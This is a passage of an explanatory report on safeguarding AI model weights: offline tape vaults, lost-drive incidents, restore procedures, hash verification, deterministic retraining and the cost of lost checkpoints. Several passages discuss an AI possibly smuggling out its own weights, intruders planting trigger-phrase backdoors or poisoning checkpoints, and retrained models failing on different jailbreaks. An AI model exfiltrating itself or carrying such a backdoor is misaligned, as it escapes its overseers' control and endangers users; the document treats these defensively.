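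Media can also disappear while in storage. In 2026 a company that runs the power grid on the Japanese island of Kyushu temporarily used an SSD because it was short of backup space. Its staff kept the drive in an unlocked cabinet inside a server room with several layers of security. They confirmed it was there on 27 April and found it missing on 26 May, according to the company's statement (Kyuden Transmission and Distribution, 2026).

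Kyuden lost a drive holding about 10.9 million customer records, which covered nearly every electricity user on Kyushu. The company interviewed 57 people and reviewed camera footage but did not find the drive, according to Fukuoka Now's *Kyuden Loses Customer Data Drive*. The broadcaster KBC reports that the drive could fit in a palm and that police accepted a report of suspected theft.

The Hong Kong and Kyushu losses both went unreported or unnoticed for about a month. A developer that took that long to notice or report a loss would have no chance to destroy a data key in time. A daily count would have revealed both losses within a day.

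These cases are weak evidence of how often tapes go missing. They are public mainly because privacy laws or regulators make organisations tell people when they lose personal data. A company that lost an encrypted tape of model weights might not have to tell anyone. An AI developer also has to plan for a skilled attacker who wants a particular tape, and none of these losses seems to have involved one.

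### The gain against ransomware

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells tape systems, advertises offline tape as protection against ransomware. That is correct as long as the tape is on a shelf, where no remote intruder can reach it. But many companies keep their cartridges in a robotic library that loads them on command, and an intruder who controls the library's software can make it load and overwrite each tape.

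Write-once cartridges protect a backup from overwriting because the drive blocks it. IBM lists a write-once version of the 30 TB cartridge but not of the 40 TB one, while Fujifilm's specification for its 40 TB cartridge includes a write-once version. Either size can easily hold a training state. Fire can still destroy a write-once tape, and a thief can read it as easily as any other tape.

In February 2011 a faulty software update at Google deleted the email of about 0.02% of Gmail users from every online copy. Google restored the messages from offline tapes, which the fault couldn't affect, and said this took longer than switching to another data center.

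In 2017 the NotPetya attack wiped nearly all the servers that controlled logins at the shipping company Maersk. These servers copied one another's data, so the company had no separate backup. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Sending its data over the slow connection from Ghana would have taken days. *Wired* later reported that an employee instead flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London. Maersk had an offline copy only by luck. A developer with a capped link would also need a courier, because sending a checkpoint over the link would take too long.

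The price is an older copy. A tape protects against a site loss from the moment it leaves the building, so the most a developer can lose is

the interval between shipments + the time to write and check each tape.

The recovery point is about 26 hours back with daily shipments and ten tape drives, and nearly eight days back with weekly shipments and one drive. Ransomware can push it back further, because the newest tapes may hold checkpoints that were already damaged.

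The vault has to keep old tapes as well as new ones. A common schedule keeps 23 copies: seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly. At ten cartridges per copy, staff would have to account for 230 cartridges, any of which someone could lose or steal. Using one cartridge per copy reduces this to 23 but makes each backup ten times slower to write and read.

Restoring a copy is also slow. The trip by road takes six hours and one drive takes another 9.7 hours to read the training state, so the cluster can't start loading it for nearly 16 hours. Splitting the state across ten cartridges and reading them in ten drives at once cuts the total to about seven hours. In either case, the drives have to be somewhere the disaster didn't reach.

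### How banks do it

US banks have an industry standard for this kind of backup, called Sheltered Harbor. They set it up after cyberattack exercises in 2015 raised the question of what would happen if an attack destroyed a bank's account records and backups. Customers who couldn't see their balances might lose confidence in other banks too.

A participating bank extracts its essential account data every night, converts it to a common format, encrypts it and puts it in a vault. The vault must be separate from the bank's own network and its ordinary backups, and nobody may change its contents. The bank also plans how to restore the data on another company's systems if its own are unavailable.

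An AI developer could copy several parts of this. The nightly schedule is frequent enough for a training run, and the separate vault avoids the weakness that ruined CloudNordic. Banks that join also agree to prepare for restoring the data, which companies often neglect after paying for the backup.

The common format is harder to adopt. It serves the scheme's purpose, which is to let another firm take over a failed bank's accounts, but an AI developer doesn't want a competitor to be able to load its checkpoints. Sheltered Harbor is a good precedent for isolating a backup but a poor one for moving it, because it doesn't require tapes or couriers. A bank can fill its vault over a network, since account records are small and no egress limit applies.

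### Keeping weights for decades

Most checkpoints in a vault are useful for a few weeks or months. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to bring old models back for users and researchers. It also gave the more speculative reason that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

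The promise was unchanged in 2026, but Anthropic words it slightly differently in the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character. There, the company makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that it will try to find a way to preserve them if it ceases to exist.

Storing many models takes little space. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 25 current and recently retired models in late November 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, but at 2 TB each they would total 50 TB, which fits on two cartridges. Running old models costs much more than storing them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it can't yet promise the same for every model because the cost rises with each one it serves.

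The harder problem is reading the tapes later. Fujifilm's compatibility table shows that an LTO-10 cartridge works only in an LTO-10 drive. The tape might last 30 years, but manufacturers will have stopped making and repairing those drives long before then. StorageReview's *LTO Program Unveils LTO-10 40TB Ultrium Cartridge* describes a roadmap to 913 TB cartridges, but future drives may not read today's cartridges.

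NASA had trouble reading its old tapes of photographs that the Lunar Orbiter spacecraft took of the Moon in the 1960s. The tapes survived, but the machines that could play them were rare and long out of production. A former NASA archivist had kept a few of the machines in her garage, and engineers spent years getting them to work again before they began recovering the pictures in 2008.

A developer can avoid that by copying everything to a new format every five to ten years, while the old drives still work. Staff can copy the encrypted data without decrypting it, so this doesn't expose the weights. But it brings every cartridge out of the vault at about the same time, and staff must destroy the old set afterwards. The encryption itself may eventually need replacing, which requires decrypting the weights inside an enclave.

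The weights are also useless without the software that runs them. A preserved model needs at least:

- the code that defines its structure
- the table that turns text into tokens
- a description of the number format, especially for 4-bit weights
- some test prompts with the exact outputs the model should give

Software written for 2026 chips may not run on the chips of 2050. A short reference version that uses ordinary arithmetic and no chip-specific instructions would run on almost anything. It would be slow, but a future engineer could use it to check a faster version. Running the test prompts would show whether the revived model behaves like the old one.

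Tapes can outlast the company that stores them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as a small and cheap step but pointed out that it depends on Anthropic's survival. He thought Anthropic could practically commit to having someone else take over the weights until they are safe to release. That custodian would need a vault, the keys, money for decades of migrations and security good enough for a model that could still be dangerous. Few institutions have all of these, and a museum or university library certainly doesn't have the security.

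A stronger objection is that some weights shouldn't survive at all. *On model weight preservation* imagines an AI so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down in an emergency. Keeping its weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. On this view, such a case is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to preserve model weights. One reply is to keep such a model the way governments keep smallpox, in storage with no connection to anything.

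An offline vault removes the danger of an AI copying the weights over a network, and the exception for extreme cases gives Anthropic another option if that isn't enough. The comparison with smallpox is only partly reassuring, however, because stored samples can be forgotten. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to hold the virus, but in 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room near Washington found six vials of it, apparently from the 1950s, that had been missing from every inventory for decades.

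## Restoring a checkpoint, or retraining without one

After losing a site, a developer can restore the model from a copy in a distant vault only if it has another secure cluster to load the copy onto. If no copy survived, the developer has to train the model again.

### The steps of a restore

A typical restore has seven steps:

1. Managers confirm that the site is lost and authorise the restore.
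2. Engineers find replacement machines in a place as secure as the old enclave.
3. The key holders meet, and a quorum releases the data key to those machines.
4. The storage site sends the encrypted checkpoint by network or courier.
5. The machines decrypt the checkpoint and check that nothing is missing or altered.
6. The training software divides the checkpoint among the new machines, which probably differ from the old ones in number or type.
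7. Engineers test the model and resume training.

The second step poses the greatest security risk. NIST's SP 800-53 says an alternate processing site should have controls equivalent to those at the primary site. But the quickest replacement may be a rented cluster with the provider's own administrators and an ordinary internet connection. An attacker who wanted the weights might even destroy the enclave to force the developer into using one. Managers will also be under pressure because idle computing time costs money, which the Foundation for American Innovation points out complicates decisions about recovery. The developer should decide in advance which sites qualify, and the key holders should refuse to release a key to any other site.

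The checkpoint also has to be complete. Besides the weights and the optimizer's averages, the software in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator, the step counters and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the run can take a different course even though its weights look plausible.

The new site needs the training data too. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 TB, nearly six times as much as a 14 TB training state. The data doesn't contain the weights, so the developer can keep an encrypted copy outside the enclave without exposing the model.

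Ordinary training software divides the examples according to the number of GPUs, so a run that resumes on a smaller cluster processes them in a different order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoid this by fixing one order for the whole run before dividing the examples among GPUs. A small record of the position in that order is enough to continue on another cluster. The number of GPUs still has to suit the batch size. Each step of their run used 288 small batches, which divide evenly among 48 or 32 GPUs but not 40.

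### Which step takes longest

The developer can look for machines, gather the key holders and bring in the data at the same time. Once the restore is authorised, the recovery time is therefore

the longest of those three + the time to decrypt, load and test the checkpoint.

The table gives rough times for a 14 TB training state.

| Step | With good preparation | With poor preparation |
|---|---|---|
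| Find secure machines | Under an hour, at a hot site | Months |
| Gather the key holders | Hours | A day or more |
| Bring in the checkpoint | 3 hours at 10 gigabits per second, or 7 by courier | 162 days, if the storage site caps its link at 1 MB/s |
| Decrypt and check it | Minutes, on many machines | Hours, on one machine |
| Load it | About half an hour | Days, if the software needs changes |

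A developer with a spare cluster might wait a day for its key holders, then spend three hours on decryption, loading and tests. A developer without one could wait six months for hardware, as experts expected Yandex to do. In that case a faster link to the backup would not noticeably shorten the wait, and the money would be better spent on reserving machines. Restoring service to users is easier, since a single rack can run the model.

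An egress limit at the new site can slow a download even though it caps only outgoing data, because under TCP, the usual protocol, the receiver acknowledges roughly every second packet. Receiving 14 TB this way means sending at least 190 GB of acknowledgements, which would take 35 days under a cap that makes stealing 2 TB of weights take a year. Modern network cards can acknowledge less often. The developer could also use a one-way link, which needs no acknowledgements, and send extra parity pieces so that the receiver can repair any losses itself.

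### Checking that the copy is right

To check that a restored copy matches the original, the developer needs a record made before the disaster. Software calculates a 32-byte hash of each chunk of the checkpoint, then a hash of the whole list. With 64 MB chunks, the list for a training state is about 7 MB, which takes two minutes to send even under the year-long cap. The developer should store the list away from the backup, so that someone who alters one can't easily alter the other. After a restore, any hash that doesn't match identifies a damaged chunk.

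A digital signature on the list shows who approved it. The signing key should stay in a hardware security module, separate from the training cluster. If someone later learns to forge signatures, the stored list still protects the older checkpoints, because it contains hashes recorded before forgery was possible.

Matching hashes prove that the files are the same, but not that the new cluster can use them. Engineers have to test that by loading the checkpoint, and should do so first on isolated machines. A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, can contain commands that run when someone loads it. An attacker who tampered with such a checkpoint could use it to attack the replacement cluster, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.

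Next, engineers run a fixed set of test prompts, like those saved with a preserved model, and compare the outputs with the ones recorded before the disaster. Large differences suggest a loading error, such as the wrong table for turning text into tokens.

Small differences between answers are normal. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's models thousands of requests with fixed random seeds and found that the answers still diverged at a few positions. The most common cause is that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote software that avoids this problem and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the software reduced the amount of text the model could process in a given time by about 61.5%,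 and another team later brought the reduction down to about 34%. That is a serious drawback for a public service, but it hardly matters for a test that takes minutes. Engineers will still have to allow for small differences if the replacement chips are of a different type.

Engineers can check the optimizer's averages, which tests on prompts don't cover, by repeating the training steps that followed the checkpoint and comparing the model's errors and the size of each update with the original log. The log is small enough to send off-site every day.

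### Tampering before the signature

A signature doesn't protect against changes an intruder made to the weights before the developer signed them. The signature is valid and every copy matches, but the restored model contains the change. Xia and colleagues write that a valid hash alone doesn't certify "the history before a checkpoint".

A fixed set of prompts probably won't reveal the change either, because an intruder could add a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase is in the prompt. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to add one.

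A stronger check is to repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint and see whether it produces the same result. Xia and colleagues developed a version of this for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check the company's work. The company records a hash for every step and can't change the records once the client has chosen which steps to check.

Checking only some of the steps can easily miss tampering. In a run of 200 steps, 10 random checks have a 5% chance of including a single altered step, and a 41% chance of including at least one of ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on the steps whose records looked most unusual. Those included 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the software had skipped the update. To be sure of catching a single altered step, a developer has to repeat the whole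 period. Even that won't reveal a change the intruder made to the training data or the code, because the repeat will produce the same result.

The developer therefore needs checkpoints from before the break-in. The security company Mandiant found a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery in the cases it investigated in 2024, so locked copies covering 30 days would often go back far enough. They might not if the intruder works for a state. US agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. An intruder with access for that long could be present before a training run begins, in which case no checkpoint from the run is certain to be clean. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends planning for long periods of hidden access and preparing specific responses to checkpoint poisoning.

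Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn in *OpGuard* that accidental errors can also stay hidden for a long time. If engineers have a test that reveals the error, they can find the newest good checkpoint by repeatedly testing the middle one and discarding half of the remaining range. With the 23 copies in the vault schedule described earlier, this takes at most five tests.

### Restore drills

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. None of GitLab's five ways of backing up or duplicating its data worked properly. The regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the warning emails never reached staff. GitLab recovered only because an engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier. Copying it back took most of a day because the disks were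 slow.

A drill would probably have exposed the failed backups and the slow disks. For an AI developer, it might also reveal that a key holder has left the company, that nobody saved a software library, or that the new cluster's storage is too slow. Slow storage may show up only at full size, as the team Lablup studied found when it went from four machines to 60.

Reliable figures on how often restores fail are scarce. Veeam reported in 2021 that 58% of recoveries failed, based on a survey of businesses. That figure is a poor guide to the risk for an AI developer, because Veeam sells backup software and benefits from alarming its customers, and because most of those businesses were restoring ordinary company data.

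SP 800-53 calls for regular tests of backup media and the integrity of the data on them. For systems that need more protection, it also calls for restoring a sample of the backup during a contingency test. It lists recovering the entire system as a further option. The SL5 draft includes none of these controls.

An ordinary full drill creates another readable copy of the weights, possibly at a less secure site. A developer can avoid this by testing the parts of a restore separately:

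- **Damage.** Storage staff compare every encrypted chunk with a list of hashes of the ciphertext. They don't need a key.
- **Keys.** A quorum unlocks the data key, and a machine inside an enclave decrypts 300 random chunks. If 1% of the chunks are faulty, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. It comes to 19 GB, about 0.14% of the training state.
- **Logistics.** Couriers and engineers go through the whole process at the replacement site with a dummy checkpoint. It has the right size and format but contains random numbers, so it is worthless to a thief.
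- **Full restore.** Engineers bring a real backup into the original enclave, load it on isolated machines, test it and erase it. The enclave already contains the weights, so this doesn't expose them anywhere new.

None of these tests runs the real checkpoint on the replacement cluster. That gap is reasonable to accept if the dummy checkpoint loads on the cluster and the real one loads in the enclave. A developer could automate the damage check and run it daily, test the keys every quarter, and do the other two tests once a year. A quorum should approve every drill that uses real keys, because a thief could disguise a theft as a drill.

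### Keeping only the recipe

A developer could decide not to send any checkpoints off-site and keep only what it needs to train the model again. This recipe includes:

- the training code, with the exact version of every library
- the settings and random seeds
- a list of the data files, with their hashes and locations
- a log of the run, including every change engineers made along the way

All of this might come to about a gigabyte, which would take a little over four hours to send under the year-long cap. The training data also has to be stored somewhere safe. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because pages change and disappear. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. If other models wrote some of the training data, the developer also has to save that text or those models.

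The recipe is itself a valuable secret. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor that learns what worked can skip much of that work, and Denain and Wu conclude that it could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

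An egress limit doesn't protect the recipe, which can get through in hours. The developer has to rely on encryption and on limiting who can read the files. An off-site copy may add little risk, though, because researchers work on the code every day and much of it is probably outside the weight enclave already. A thief would also need the data and a very large cluster to use the recipe, but could run stolen weights immediately.

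### Why a rerun gives a different model

Training a model twice with the same recipe usually produces two similar models with different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

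A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. *DASH* (2026) compared repeated calculations of the same gradients. The gradients differed by around 0.0001 with ordinary software and were identical with deterministic software, which fixes the order of addition. Each difference slightly changes the weights, which changes the next gradients, so the runs can drift far apart over many steps.

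*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes retraining Pythia-160M, a small public model, with the same starting weights and data order. The researchers measured how closely two models were related by how easily one picked up a hidden trait when trained on the other's outputs. The rerun was only about as close to the original as a model that had seen the data in a different order. Another rerun used a newer version of the training software, and the researchers later realised that this version calculated the learning rate differently. A developer that saved the settings but not the exact software could make the same mistake.

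A retrained model needs its own safety tests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with a billion weights from the same seed. After the same safety training, the reruns answered a different set of harmful prompts than the original did. The difference was almost as large as for models trained from a new seed. Prompts that customers tuned for the old model might also work less well on the new one.

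### Exact reruns

Developers can remove these differences, with varying effort. DeepSeek-AI reports "minimal performance overhead" from the deterministic software it used to train DeepSeek-V4. Results had varied partly because several processors added to the same total in whatever order they finished. DeepSeek's software gives each processor its own total and combines the totals in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

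Deterministic software gives the same result on the same kind of machine, but not necessarily on another kind. After a site loss, the replacement chips may well be a newer model. Donaghy and colleagues solved this problem for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum, made all machines round the same way and calculated each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They also published a hash for every step, so anyone repeating the run can find the first step where their result differs.

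Making training exactly reproducible across different chips made it about five times as expensive as training with optimised standard software. At that ratio, a $500 million run would cost $2.5 billion, and the extra $2 billion would only guarantee an identical rerun after a disaster that will probably never happen. The ratio might fall as the software improves, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem". But even if the guarantee added nothing to the cost of training, the developer would still have to pay for the whole run again after a disaster.

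Deterministic training is more useful together with an old checkpoint. If a week-old copy survives, the developer has to repeat a week of work either way, but deterministic training on the same kind of chips reproduces the lost model exactly, and the developer can use the hashes to prove it. The safety tests from that week are then valid again.

### What a lost checkpoint costs

The expected loss per year from a disaster is

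yearly chance of the event × (cost of the work since the last surviving copy + cost of the delay).

An illustrative training run costs $500 million and lasts 100 days, or $5 million a day. If a disaster leaves only a 7-day-old copy, the developer loses $35 million of work. If a disaster on day 80 leaves no copy, the developer loses $400 million. The table shows the expected loss from each case, excluding losses from delay, for a quiet country and a country at war.

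| Newest usable copy | Work lost | Expected yearly loss at 1 in 1,000 | Expected yearly loss at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days old | $35 million | $35,000 | $1.75 million |
| 30 days old, because an intruder altered the newer ones | $150 million | $150,000 | $7.5 million |
| None, on day 80 | $400 million | $400,000 | $20 million |

Even these figures overstate the risk to a single run, because it lasts only 100 days and a disaster would on average come halfway through. With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss without any copy is

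(1 / 1,000) × (100 / 365) × $250 million ≈ $68,000.

Weekly off-site copies would reduce that to about $6,000. The saving of roughly $62,000 is less than many guards earn in a year, so in a quiet country the risk of fire alone hardly justifies sending the training state off-site. If sabotage and mistakes raise the chance of losing every on-site copy to 1 in 50 a year, the saving grows to about $1.2 million per run, which would pay for a modest vault.

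Backups are more valuable when delay is expensive. If each day of delay also costs $5 million, every day of lost work costs twice as much, because the developer pays for the computing again and finishes a day later. On day 80, a 7-day-old copy would then save $730 million instead of $365 million. But a six-month wait for replacement machines would cost about $900 million with or without a backup, so a developer that worries mainly about delay should secure the machines first.

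After training ends, the full $500 million is at risk for as long as the model is in use, along with the income the model would earn during months of retraining.

The $500 million figure is high but realistic. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about that much in 2024 on all its final runs combined. By their figures, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent about $30 million on final runs over roughly a year, so even losing everything would cost them far less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026 that put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The research group Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. At $1 billion, every loss in the table would double.

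These sums cover only the final run. In Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, the other $4.5 billion went toward working out what to train and how. A developer that loses its weights but keeps its code and experimental records still has most of what that money bought. The records are small and contain no weights, so the developer should back them up off-site before it does the same for any checkpoint.
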